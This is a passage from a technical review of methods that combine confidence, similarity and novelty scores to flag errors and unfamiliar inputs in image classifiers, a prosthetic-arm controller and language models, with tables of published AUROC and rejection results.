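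SIRC was tested on classifiers trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with nine collections of novel images. For a ResNet-50, base probability separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.904 and from novel inputs with an average AUROC of 0.910. SIRC with the residual raised the average for novel inputs to 0.926 and left the AUROC for errors at 0.904. ViM, which adds a residual to a score based on the logits, did about as well on novel inputs (0.923) but much worse on errors (0.806).

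About 85 per cent of the average gain came from computer-generated noise and pictures of textures. On near-novel inputs, which come from ImageNet classes similar to the familiar ones, AUROC was 0.856 for base probability and 0.855 for SIRC.

SIRC's formula protected the system from a bad feature score. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual alone had an AUROC of 0.38, well below chance, but SIRC had an AUROC of 0.955, close to the 0.958 for base probability. At the threshold that kept 95 per cent of right answers, ViM let through 45 per cent of these frames, while its logit-based part alone let through 14 per cent. Xia and Bouganis also found that base probability alone is the better choice when errors on familiar inputs account for most of the loss.

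### GPify and the meaning of a percentile

Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krüger (2026), in *GPify*, wanted a score that users could read as a probability. They train a normalising flow, a network that estimates how common each feature vector is among familiar inputs, and turn its output into a percentile, r. For K classes, the score is

GPify = 1/K + (p − 1/K) × r.

The score equals the base probability when r is 1 and falls to 1/K, the confidence of a random guess, when r is 0. With a percentile of 0.01, the four-class case scores 0.25 + 0.72 × 0.01, or about 0.26.

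The percentile r is a p-value, not the probability that an input is familiar, so it does not support Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues' interpretation of the score as the joint probability that the input is familiar and the answer is right. If the flow is accurate, half of all familiar inputs have an r below 0.5. A typical familiar input with a base probability of 0.97 and an r of 0.5 scores only 0.61, even if 97 per cent of such answers are right. The order of the scores may still be useful.

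The flow needs unlabeled familiar inputs, and the researchers got better results with 4,000 images the classifier had not seen in training. They compute r by comparing a new input with samples drawn from the flow. They recommend tuning how widely those samples spread, which requires labels showing which answers are right or wrong.

Their experiments directly compare combination rules, because they also put the flow's output into SIRC. The familiar images came from 100 ImageNet classes and the novel ones from 50 others. Each cell gives two AUROCs, the first for separating right answers from errors and the second for separating right answers from novel inputs.

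| Classifier | Base probability | Flow alone | SIRC with the flow | GPify, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 0.897, 0.865 | 0.809, 0.870 | 0.899, 0.875 | 0.905, 0.945 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.876, 0.838 | 0.822, 0.822 | 0.878, 0.837 | 0.878, 0.838 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.833, 0.808 | 0.859, 0.854 | 0.844, 0.823 | 0.862, 0.849 |
| Swin-B | 0.909, 0.870 | 0.864, 0.861 | 0.913, 0.879 | 0.905, 0.883 |

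GPify's large gain with ResNet34 did not recur with the other three classifiers, and it shrank to 0.891 when the researchers computed percentiles from the flow's training images instead of samples. With EfficientNet-B0, neither rule improved novelty detection. With ViT-B16, the flow alone was better than base probability even at detecting errors, which contradicts the assumption behind SIRC about the second score. SIRC limits that score's influence, so it gained less there than GPify did. The better rule therefore depends on how the indicators behave in each classifier.

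### CoCoA and the product of two uncertainties

For language models, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply the model's uncertainty about an answer by the answer's average dissimilarity to other answers sampled from the same model:

uncertainty = u × average of (1 − sᵢ).

Here u might be 1 minus the probability of the whole answer, or the negative logarithm of that probability. A separate language model rates the answer's similarity to the i-th sample, sᵢ, from 0 to 1. If u is 0.20 and the average dissimilarity is 0.45, the combined score is 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09.

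Multiplying confidences gives a low score if any one indicator has low confidence. Multiplying uncertainties has the opposite effect, because one indicator with low uncertainty is enough to make the combined uncertainty low. The four-class case would have an uncertainty of 0.03 × 0.70, or 0.021. An input with a base probability of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.70 would rank as less certain, with an uncertainty of 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.03. In CoCoA, a model that gives the same false answer every time has an uncertainty of zero, whatever the token probabilities.

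The rule still worked well on average. Vashurin and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B on question answering, translation and summarisation. They used the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 when a score is no better than random at choosing which answers to reject and 1 when it is perfect. With sequence probability as the measure of u, CoCoA beat both of its parts for every model on every kind of task. These are the results for Llama:

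| Task | Answer probability alone | Dissimilarity alone | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Translation | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Summarisation | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

The two parts can evidently contain different information even though both come from the same model. The gain was large for translation and small for question answering. On summaries, dissimilarity was almost useless on its own but still improved the product.

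Adding the two parts worked less well than multiplying them. Vashurin and colleagues say that a sum underemphasizes the interaction between confidence and consistency. Scale may also matter, because the negative logarithm of a probability has no upper limit and can outweigh a dissimilarity that never exceeds 1. A sum therefore requires choosing a coefficient to weight the parts. This is unnecessary for a product, because multiplying either part by a positive constant leaves the order of the products unchanged.

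CoCoA needs no labels, but it needs several sampled answers for each question. CoCoA Light, a version that needs less computation, trains a small network to use the language model's internal features to predict the average dissimilarity. Training requires sampled answers to unlabelled questions, but afterwards one answer per question is enough. On question answering with Llama, CoCoA Light's ratio was only 0.002 lower than CoCoA's. Both versions depend on a suitable measure of similarity, and a general-purpose one may miss a small mistake in a chain of reasoning. In creative writing, varied answers are normal and don't indicate uncertainty.

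### VecUQ-OT and an order for vectors

*Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues, 2025) presents VecUQ-OT, a method that keeps the indicators as a vector and ranks the vectors, instead of combining the indicators with a formula such as a sum or product. For a single indicator, a percentile shows how extreme a value is, but vectors have no natural order. For example, it isn't obvious whether (0.03, 0.70) indicates more uncertainty than (0.40, 0.20).

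The method orders the vectors using optimal transport, which here means matching two sets of points so that the sum of the squared distances between matched points is as small as possible. It matches the vectors of held-out familiar inputs to a standard set of reference points. A new input's score is the distance of its matched position from the origin. Vectors that are extreme compared with those of familiar inputs should end up far from the origin and get high scores.

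For speed and stability, the program uses a smoothed matching that places a new vector at a weighted average of the reference points. If an input is so unusual that its vector is far from all the reference points, their weights become nearly equal and the vector lands near the middle instead of at the edge. To correct this, the method adds artificial vectors at the corners of a box that extends to five times the largest familiar value of each indicator. This adds 2^m − 1 vectors for m indicators, which is 7 for three indicators and 1,023 for ten.

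VecUQ-OT combines indicators using familiar inputs but no labels. On image classifiers, it combined Mahalanobis distance with three measures calculated from an ensemble's predictions. The combined score's average AUROC was 0.874 for detecting novel inputs, compared with 0.872 for the best single measure, and 0.880 for detecting errors, compared with 0.882. Mahalanobis distance alone averaged 0.661 and 0.639 on these tasks, so including a poor indicator did little harm, but the combination hardly improved on the best single measure.

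The results were somewhat better for language models. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the average prediction-rejection ratio was 0.594, compared with 0.584 for the best variant of CoCoA. This gain is small, and the resulting score is much harder to explain than a product.

### What graded answers add

The tuned ensemble in UQLM, a software toolkit by Bouchard and Chauhan, is a weighted average whose weights are tuned on graded answers. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The user can choose the weights that give the best AUROC and then set a threshold, or choose the weights and threshold together. For the second option, Bouchard and Chauhan maximise the F1 score, which balances the share of accepted answers that are right against the share of right answers that the system accepts.

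The ensemble was tested on six sets of 1,000 questions. Each fifth of a set was used in turn for testing, after tuning on the other four fifths. The table gives F1 scores for answers by Gemini 1.0 Pro, which is now several generations old.

| Question set | Best single score | Tuned ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open (open questions) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.58 | 0.62 |
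| AI2-ARC (science) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| PopQA (facts) | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The ensemble beat the best single score on one set, tied with it on two and lost to it on three. This comparison slightly favors the single score, because the best one changed from set to set and was chosen after the results were known. But a team with graded answers could also use them to choose a single score, and these results suggest that this would work about as well as the ensemble.

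Bouchard and Chauhan also tried logistic regression and found that most of its individual components outperformed it, so training on graded answers does not guarantee a better combined score. This result is surprising, since a regression can give nearly all its weight to one component. The weights may have been unstable because the components were closely related or there were too few graded answers.

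Dadalto and colleagues gained more from labels when they tried every subset of their fourteen scores. The best four scores together had an average AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.898 for all fourteen under Fisher's method. However, they chose the four using the same novel images they tested them on, so the gain would probably be smaller on other images. The best four also differed between distantly and closely related classes, so a team would need examples of the kind of novelty it expects in order to choose a subset.

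An operator can use familiar inputs alone to set a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of them under any of these rules. But the operator needs graded answers to measure how many of the accepted answers are wrong, even if the weights were set without them.

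## Whether combined scores detect novel inputs better in classifiers

Combined scores can detect novel inputs much better than the model's probability alone when the combiner has been trained on similar novel inputs. Without such training, the gains are mostly small and depend on the network and the kind of novelty. Most of the tests measure how well the scores detect novel inputs, not errors on familiar ones.

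### A combiner trained on novel images

The largest gains come from species recognition. *COOD* (Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2024) used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to combine 19 measures from an image classifier. The measures include base probability, distances to the 30 nearest training images, the entropy of those neighbours' true classes, and how well the classifier had done on the neighbours. They do not include the entropy of the classifier's own output. All 19 depend on the same classifier's features.

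One of the classifiers recognises 972 groups of Norwegian vertebrates and is right 86.3 per cent of the time. The researchers set each score's threshold so that the score rejected 1 per cent of the familiar images the classifier got right. The table gives the share of other images that each score then rejected.

| Kind of image | Test images | Base probability | COOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-novel: no organisms | 5,706 | 55.3% | 94.6% |
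| Intermediate: Norwegian non-vertebrates | 5,617 | 57.7% | 91.3% |
| Near-novel: non-Norwegian vertebrates | 230 | 28.7% | 65.7% |
| Confident errors on familiar groups | 941 | 8.1% | 15.1% |
| Other errors on familiar groups | 833 | 35.3% | 36.3% |

The confident errors in this table had a base probability above 0.80 and a predicted group only distantly related to the true one. COOD found nearly twice as many of them as base probability did, but missed 85 per cent. It was hardly better than base probability on the other errors.

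Two more classifiers gave similar results for novelty. Detection of far-novel images rose from 19.3 to 85.8 per cent for a model that sorts organisms into eight broad categories, and from 54.3 to 83.3 per cent for one trained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Detection of confident errors rose from 0 to 22.5 per cent with the first model and stayed at 0 with the second.

Recalculating base probability with a softmax temperature of 2 worked better on average than plain base probability, and part of COOD's advantage over the plain version may come from including the recalculated one. However, Hogeweg and colleagues report that COOD also beat the recalculated probability by a large margin on all three datasets, so the other measures added information.

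The results also depended on what the combiner was trained to reject. For the eight-category model, a combiner trained to separate familiar images from novel ones detected 87.4 per cent of the novel images and rejected 7.6 per cent of the errors on familiar ones. A combiner trained to separate correct answers from everything else detected 86.5 per cent and rejected 27.4 per cent. Including errors in the training lowered novelty detection by about one percentage point and more than tripled the share of errors rejected.

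COOD's main limitation is that it needs examples of novel inputs for training. Its random forest appears to have learned from four fifths of each novel collection before being tested on the remaining fifth. The near-novel collection seems to contain one image per species, so the test species were probably new to the random forest, but they came from the same source as the training species. The results don't show how well COOD would detect a kind of novelty absent from its training.

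A combiner trained on some kinds of novel input may fail to detect others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third category for everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third category, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. A combiner that sees only 19 summary measures might adapt better than a network trained on the images themselves, but that would need its own test.

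### Two distances without novel examples

COMBOOD needs only familiar data. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, add two distance scores computed from one classifier. One uses the distance to nearby training images in the next-to-last layer, after scaling every vector to length 1. The other is a Mahalanobis distance based on the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer, so it draws on the full depth of the network. Apart from a constant,

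score = −√n × ln(neighbour distance) − (Mahalanobis distance)²/2,

where n is the number of values in the feature vector. A low score indicates novelty.

The formula has no adjustable weight, but the two terms have very different ranges. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so with 512 features the first term can't fall below −15.7, while the second has no lower limit. The Mahalanobis distance therefore largely determines the score for very unfamiliar inputs, which may help explain why most of the larger gains are on far-novel images. The table gives average AUROCs.

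| Familiar images | Novel images | Mahalanobis alone | Neighbours alone | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.848 | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.905 | 0.930 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.708 | 0.802 | 0.788 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.628 | 0.808 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.882 | 0.980 | 0.984 |

In the far-novel test for CIFAR-100, COMBOOD had a higher average AUROC than either distance alone because each distance was the weaker one on a different collection. On house numbers, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.988, neighbour distance 0.842 and COMBOOD 0.977. On handwritten digits, the figures were 0.604, 0.824 and 0.777. COMBOOD was worse than the better distance on both collections.

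The researchers also tested COMBOOD on scanned documents, where it made 39 wrong decisions on 500 test images, compared with 79 for neighbour distance. They did not include base probability in their comparisons, so their results show that adding a second distance can improve on the first, but not whether either distance adds to the model's own confidence.

### Which scores win on which inputs

In 2023, Jaeger and others introduced FD-Shifts, a benchmark that tests confidence scores on ordinary errors and several kinds of unfamiliar input. They found that no score consistently outperformed the softmax baseline.

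Later benchmarks mostly support the conclusion that no score is best in every setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reviews several of them. In one, which tested 21 scores on 56 versions of a ResNet-50, no score was best for every training method. In a medical imaging benchmark, no score beat the baseline probability score across all sources of failure, while in another, feature-based scores performed best.

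Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tested 22 scores. They used VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer (ViT) fine-tuned from existing weights. The familiar data were four sets of small photographs. They sorted the novel collections into near, intermediate and far by distance in the embedding space of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text. For each setting, they identified the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

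| What the score had to detect | Best scores on VGG-13 | Best scores on the ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | Base probability and related scores | Base probability and related scores |
| Near-novel images | Scores based on the size of the logits | No consistent winner |
| Intermediate images | Closeness to class averages or distance from class boundaries, and one logit score | Reconstruction error |
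| Far-novel images | Closeness to class averages or neighbours, and distance from class boundaries | Mainly residual-based scores |

(Reconstruction error is a similar measure to the residual that SIRC uses.)

NNGuide and ViM both combine logits with features. NNGuide was often among the best scores on VGG-13 for near-novel and far-novel images, and ViM was among the best in some ViT tests. Neither was best in every test, and on both networks the scores that best detected errors were computed from the output probabilities. The novelty tests compared novel images only with familiar images that the classifier got right, so they don't measure how well a score ranks errors.

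The researchers link these differences to how tightly each network groups its training images. In VGG-13, images of the same class lie close to their average, and the averages line up with the classifier's weights, so closeness to a class average is a good sign that an image is familiar. The fine-tuned ViTs group their classes more loosely, and reconstruction errors and residuals work better for them.

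This pattern might let a user choose scores without examples of novel inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a model on eight measures of the grouping in VGG-13 and used it to propose about 8 of the 22 scores for ResNet-18. The shortfall from the best of all 22 scores was 55 to 80 per cent smaller for the best score on that list than for the strongest fixed choice. Much of this gain comes from counting only the best score on the list, which the user would still have to identify. For far-novel images, the average shortfall was 2.57 for the fixed choice, 1.43 for a random list of the same length and 0.50 for the proposed list. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned ViTs, the proposed lists did about as well as random ones.

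### Rankings that change with the training seed

Retraining the same network can change which score works best. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, repeated the training with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made during training. They compared seven novelty scores using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), another ranking measure for which higher is better.

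A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had nearly the same accuracy with every seed, averaging 92.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when the novel images were house numbers, the AUPR of neighbour distance varied by 44.5 points between seeds, around an average of 74.5. Neighbour distance ranked second of the seven scores with one seed and last with another. Base probability never ranked below fourth, and its AUPR varied by only 4.0 points around an average of 83.8.

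The rankings were more stable for near-novel images. When the same networks had to detect images from CIFAR-100, two logit-based scores came first and second with every seed, and base probability came third. Base probability had an average AUPR of 83.8, compared with about 62 for both neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance. Combining it with either of these weaker distance scores would have risked worse detection.

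Drawing a different random sample of novel images barely affected the rankings, so most of the instability came from training. Altering the training images also had a large effect. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, neighbour distance detected 51 per cent of images of house numbers after training with geometric changes such as rotation, but only 0.1 per cent after training on images with patches blanked out. Base probability detected 39 per cent and 23 per cent in the same two cases.

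These results make it hard to rely on small gains, such as COMBOOD's half a point on near-novel CIFAR-10 images. Rajasekaran and colleagues found most of their improvements over neighbour distance statistically significant, but their test compares decisions on the same images, so it can't show whether the improvements would hold after retraining. Retraining could also change which weights work best in a composite score, so a team that tunes them on one network should check them again whenever it retrains the model.

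### How novel inputs come to look familiar

A novel input can fall inside a known cluster because the network never learned the features that would distinguish it. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy. This task requires features that separate animals from vehicles and airplanes from trucks, but not cats from dogs. When they tested the network on images of dogs, the dogs' feature vectors almost completely overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The classifier computes its logits from the same vectors, so a dog will often get the same high probability as a cat.

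In other cases the features contain the difference, but irrelevant variation hides it. Suppose a feature vector has 500 independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar inputs. Novel inputs are identical except that one value is higher by 3. The squared distance from the familiar average is about 500 for familiar inputs, give or take 32, and about 509 for novel ones, so the AUROC is only about 0.58. A score based only on the value that differs would have an AUROC of 0.97.

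Li and colleagues measured this effect in four networks trained on ImageNet. Keeping only the most useful directions of variation raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But they needed novel images to choose those directions, and directions that helped detect one collection of novel images made detection worse on others. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier filtered the features using familiar data alone. On VGG-13, this improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, but it still wasn't among the best scores.

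Background and style can also make a new object look familiar, because the embedding of a photograph may describe them as well as the object. Suppose half of the vector describes the object, the other half describes the background, and the halves have equal magnitude, so that the overall cosine similarity is the average of the similarities for the two halves. An unknown species of duck on a lake might match a training photograph with a similarity of 0.20 for the bird and 0.95 for the background, or 0.58 overall. A duck of a known species in a car park might score 0.95 for the bird and 0.10 for the background, or 0.53 overall. Embedding similarity would then rank the unknown duck as more familiar.

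Evidence for this mechanism is less direct. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents a method that checks parts of an image for signs of novelty. It reports that most methods did noticeably worse on versions of ObjectNet, whose photographs have cluttered backgrounds, partly hidden objects and extreme viewpoints. The result is consistent with interference from the background, but the hidden objects and extreme viewpoints could also have caused it.

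A score can correctly flag an input as unfamiliar even when the model can still handle it. Examples include scans from another hospital and typed digits shown to a model trained on handwriting. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 scans from a new machine. If the system rejects 600 of them based on a similarity score, regardless of whether the model's answer is right, it withholds about 540 right answers to avoid about 60 wrong ones.

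Training a classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar images can reduce accuracy on altered images of familiar classes. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly across the known classes when it is shown examples of novel images. This improved the detection of most new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar classes whose images had changed in harmless ways, such as added noise.

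### Whether combining scores answers the criticism

Li and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause: none of the measures shows whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are, while base probability and entropy measure how clearly the classifier favors one known class. The researchers therefore doubt that better formulas can solve the problem for a classifier trained only on familiar classes.

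Model probability and entropy measure uncertainty about the label rather than novelty, so they can miss novel images and flag familiar ones. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, scores based on the logits accepted more than 60 per cent of novel images on average when thresholds were set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. Familiar photographs with several valid labels often had high uncertainty, and the scores separated them from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

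They also trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Using the same kind of threshold on its uncertainty scores, they accepted more than 95 per cent of examples from SNLI, a different collection. SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may well have answered many of those examples correctly. Accepting those would be a failure only of novelty detection.

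A combined score can solve some of these problems, because base probability and similarity sometimes fail on different inputs:

| Case | Model's own confidence | Similarity to training data | Likely effect of combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photograph with several valid labels | Low | High | Similarity helps to show that the input is familiar |
| Confident answer far from the training data | High | Low | Similarity can warn of novelty |
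| Dog placed among the cats | High | High | No improvement |
| Right answer on a harmlessly changed input | Often high | Low | The score may reject a right answer |

To test this, Li and colleagues rescaled base probability and Mahalanobis distance and added them. The sum beat both individual scores on pictures of textures for some networks, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist photographs or near-novel images from ImageNet. ViM did not consistently beat the two individual scores either. Combining the indicators therefore helped in some cases but didn't remove the main problem.

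Even perfect knowledge of the familiar data is not enough to detect novel inputs as well as possible. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and novel ones follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score based on how common an input is among familiar data is the same for −2 and 2, and its AUROC is 0.86. If we know that novel inputs tend to be larger, we can use the input's value as the score, which raises the AUROC to 0.92. The extra information is the density ratio in the optimal rule of Franc and colleagues.

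COOD's large gains are consistent with this argument, because its combiner had examples of novel inputs. Li and colleagues accept that such examples can help if they represent the novel inputs the system will receive. They consider this condition unrealistic for many uses, such as autonomous driving, where each unexpected situation may be different.

Their estimate of unavoidable error is less certain. They trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and novel images and treated the gap between its AUROC and 1 as error that no feature-based method could remove. A non-linear method might find differences that a linear classifier misses, so the unavoidable error could be smaller than they estimated.

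The argument is also weaker for a separate encoder, which may keep information that the classifier has discarded. But Li and colleagues estimate that even the largest DINO-v2 model had more than 5 per cent unavoidable error on near-novel ImageNet images.

### Rejecting foreign signals in a prosthetic arm

If a prosthetic arm accepts a foreign signal, it can make an unwanted movement. In *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control*, Shinde, Shete and Mehendale (2026) trained a random forest to recognise hand opening, hand closing and wrist bending from electrical muscle signals. They recorded 13 people without limb loss and also used an existing dataset. They compared base probability, entropy and the margin between the two highest probabilities, but not embedding similarity.

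The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of foreign signal from the trained movements.

| Foreign signal | Base probability | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscles at rest | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.861 |
| Sensors moved about 2 cm | 0.784 | 0.798 | 0.812 |
| Movements absent from training | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.768 |

Entropy detected novel inputs slightly better than base probability every time, and the margin did better still. The rest of the output distribution therefore held some information about novelty that the top probability lacked, though the gains were at most 0.03. All three scores did worst on untrained movements, for which the classifier has no correct answer. When the sensors have moved, a correct answer still exists, but Shinde and colleagues don't report how often the classifier gave it, so we can't tell from the detection figures whether rejecting those signals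 would help.

The arm's controller rejected signals whose base probability was below 0.65. It rejected 80.9 per cent of resting signals and 81.5 per cent of untrained movements, but also 17.6 per cent of trained ones. Accuracy on the trained movements it accepted was 92.6 per cent, up from 80.2 per cent without rejection. The other 7.4 per cent received a wrong label even though their base probability was above the threshold.

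A score that rejects 81.5 per cent of untrained movements and 17.6 per cent of trained ones would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.82, but the AUROC here is 0.741. The two results may come from different mixtures of recordings, so the claim that the controller stops four in five untrained movements needs confirmation.

Shinde and colleagues also combined the threshold with a majority vote over five successive predictions. On trained movements, the threshold alone reduced the share of wrong commands from 19.8 to 8.6 per cent, and voting alone reduced it to 9.4 per cent. Using both reduced it to 5.0 per cent. If the two safeguards had worked independently, the figure would have been about 4.1 per cent, but they partly caught the same errors. Using both also increased the median delay before a command from 0.60 to 1.95 seconds.

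## Whether outside scores add to a language model's own confidence

The usual outside score for a language model measures how well several answers from the same model agree. It often improves on a single confidence value, but it fails when the model repeats a false answer every time. Another score compares a question with earlier ones that the model got right or wrong, which adds evidence from outside the model. In a test on three GPT-4.1 models, this evidence raised the AUROC of stated confidence by only about 0.015 on average.

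### What changes with a language model

Developers rarely publish a language model's training data, so users can seldom measure how similar a question is to those data. Users can instead compare the question with a collection of their own, such as questions whose answers someone has checked. Low similarity shows that the question is unlike that collection, but the model's training data may contain thousands like it.

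Many commercial services return only text, without token probabilities, so users have to ask the model to state its confidence, or sample several answers and compare them. Even when a service returns probabilities, an answer's probability is split among its different wordings. A model that is sure the answer is Paris might give "Paris" and "It is Paris" a probability of 0.5 each, so the probability of either wording understates the model's confidence in the answer.

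In this field, "embedding similarity" often refers to agreement among sampled answers, as in CoCoA and UQLM, rather than closeness to known data.

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) trained a combiner for a system that finds answers in a passage, using the system's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. It trained the combiner on familiar questions mixed with one kind of unfamiliar question, then tested it on another kind. At 80 per cent accuracy, the system could answer 56 per cent of questions with the combiner and 48 per cent with base probability alone. Since most of the inputs came from the system's own output, the gain probably came more from the graded examples of unfamiliar questions than from any outside information.

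Ren and others (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, combined two scores for summarisation and translation models that they had trained on known datasets. They added the percentile of an embedding distance to the percentile of perplexity, which rises as the model's token probabilities fall. On unfamiliar inputs, the sum predicted output quality better than perplexity alone. The embeddings came from the model's own layers, so the distance was based on internal features, as are many of the distances used with image classifiers.

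### Wrong answers with zero entropy

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample. The test used 1,000 questions from each of three collections: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). Each model answered each question once for grading and ten more times, with greater randomness, to calculate semantic entropy. Another language model graded the answers against reference answers.

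For a large share of the TriviaQA questions, Qwen3 4B's ten sampled answers agreed, so semantic entropy was zero or almost zero. Some of these answers were wrong, and no threshold on semantic entropy could separate them from the right ones.

Part of the problem is the small number of samples. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 90 per cent of the time, ten independent samples will all contain it in 35 per cent of cases. With ten samples, entropy is zero when all agree and at least 0.33 nats otherwise, the minimum occurring when nine agree and one differs. More samples would help to distinguish an answer the model gives 90 per cent of the time from one it gives 99.9 per cent of the time, but would not help with a false answer that it gives practically every time.

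A much smaller test suggests that the problem isn't limited to these four models. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families the same 100 TriviaQA questions. The models made 17 errors between them, and for 6 of those errors, three further samples all supported the wrong answer. Adding agreement between samples to stated confidence brought no reliable improvement.

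### Reading the model's internal state

Phillips and colleagues tried to separate correct from incorrect zero-entropy answers with a correctness probe. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts, from the model's internal values just before it starts to write, whether the answer will be right. A second logistic regression combined the probe's output with semantic entropy. For each model and collection, they used 700 questions for training, 150 for setting thresholds and 150 for testing.

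The table gives AUROCs for TriviaQA. The last column is the Spearman correlation between the two scores, which is 1 when both scores produce the same ranking.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both combined | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.34 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.50 |

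The correlations between the two scores are moderate, so the scores could catch different errors. Qwen's zero-entropy answers had a wide range of probe scores, and the wrong answers often had a higher predicted risk.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining the probe with another score generally helps, but the benefit depends on which score the combination is compared with. Adding semantic entropy to the probe raised AUROC in all 12 pairings of model and collection, but adding the probe to semantic entropy raised it in only 5. Averaged over the four models, adding the probe to semantic entropy changed AUROC from 0.83 to 0.84 on TriviaQA, from 0.76 to 0.74 on BioASQ and from 0.70 to 0.69 on MedicalQA. Adding the probe to a weaker score, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, helped more often, raising AUROC in 10 of the 12 pairings. Many of these differences are small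 for a test of 150 questions.

One likely reason the regression gets worse with more information is that it was trained on the same 700 answers as the probe. The probe's predictions would have been more accurate on those answers than on new ones, so the regression would have given them too much weight. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this bias and consider it mild.

The combined scores look better when users want few errors among the answers they accept. They improved the area under the risk-coverage curve, minus the smallest possible area, over semantic entropy alone in 7 of the 12 pairings. For Ministral on BioASQ, they could bring the error rate much below 15 per cent without rejecting nearly every answer, which scores based only on entropy could not do. Semantic entropy still had the higher AUROC there (0.811 against 0.791). A few confident errors at the top of the ranking hardly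 affect AUROC, but they can make a strict error target unreachable.

None of this improvement came from an outside score. The probe needs several hundred graded answers and access to the model's internal values, which commercial services usually withhold. Still, the result shows that a model can hold information about its likely errors that the agreement among its answers doesn't reveal.

### Agreement among answers and closeness to the options

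Similarity among a model's answers and similarity to something outside them can differ greatly in usefulness. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on medical exam questions from MedQA and graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the questions without the four answer options, and each wrote out its reasoning four times per question.

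For agreement, a program embedded a short version of each final answer and averaged the cosine similarity between pairs. For closeness to the options, it cut the reasoning into overlapping windows of 30 words and embedded the second-to-last window and each of the four options. It then measured the cosine distance, d, between the window and each option, averaged over the four pieces of reasoning, and picked the nearest option. The confidence in option j is

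e^(βdⱼ) / (sum of e^(βd) over the four options).

The researchers fitted β to training questions, and for Gemini on MedQA it was about −25. With that value, if the options were at distances of 0.30, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.40, the nearest would get a confidence of 0.66.

They also trained a logistic regression on five features: agreement, closeness, whether the answers' wording matched, how much the reasoning shifted from one window to the next, and whether the two models agreed. The table gives AUROCs.

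| Questions and model | Agreement among answers | Closeness to options | All five features | Four features, without closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Gemini | 0.562 | 0.821 | 0.826 | 0.577 |
| MedQA, Claude | 0.549 | 0.753 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| GPQA, Gemini | 0.530 | 0.710 | 0.701 | 0.560 |
| GPQA, Claude | 0.466 | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.605 |

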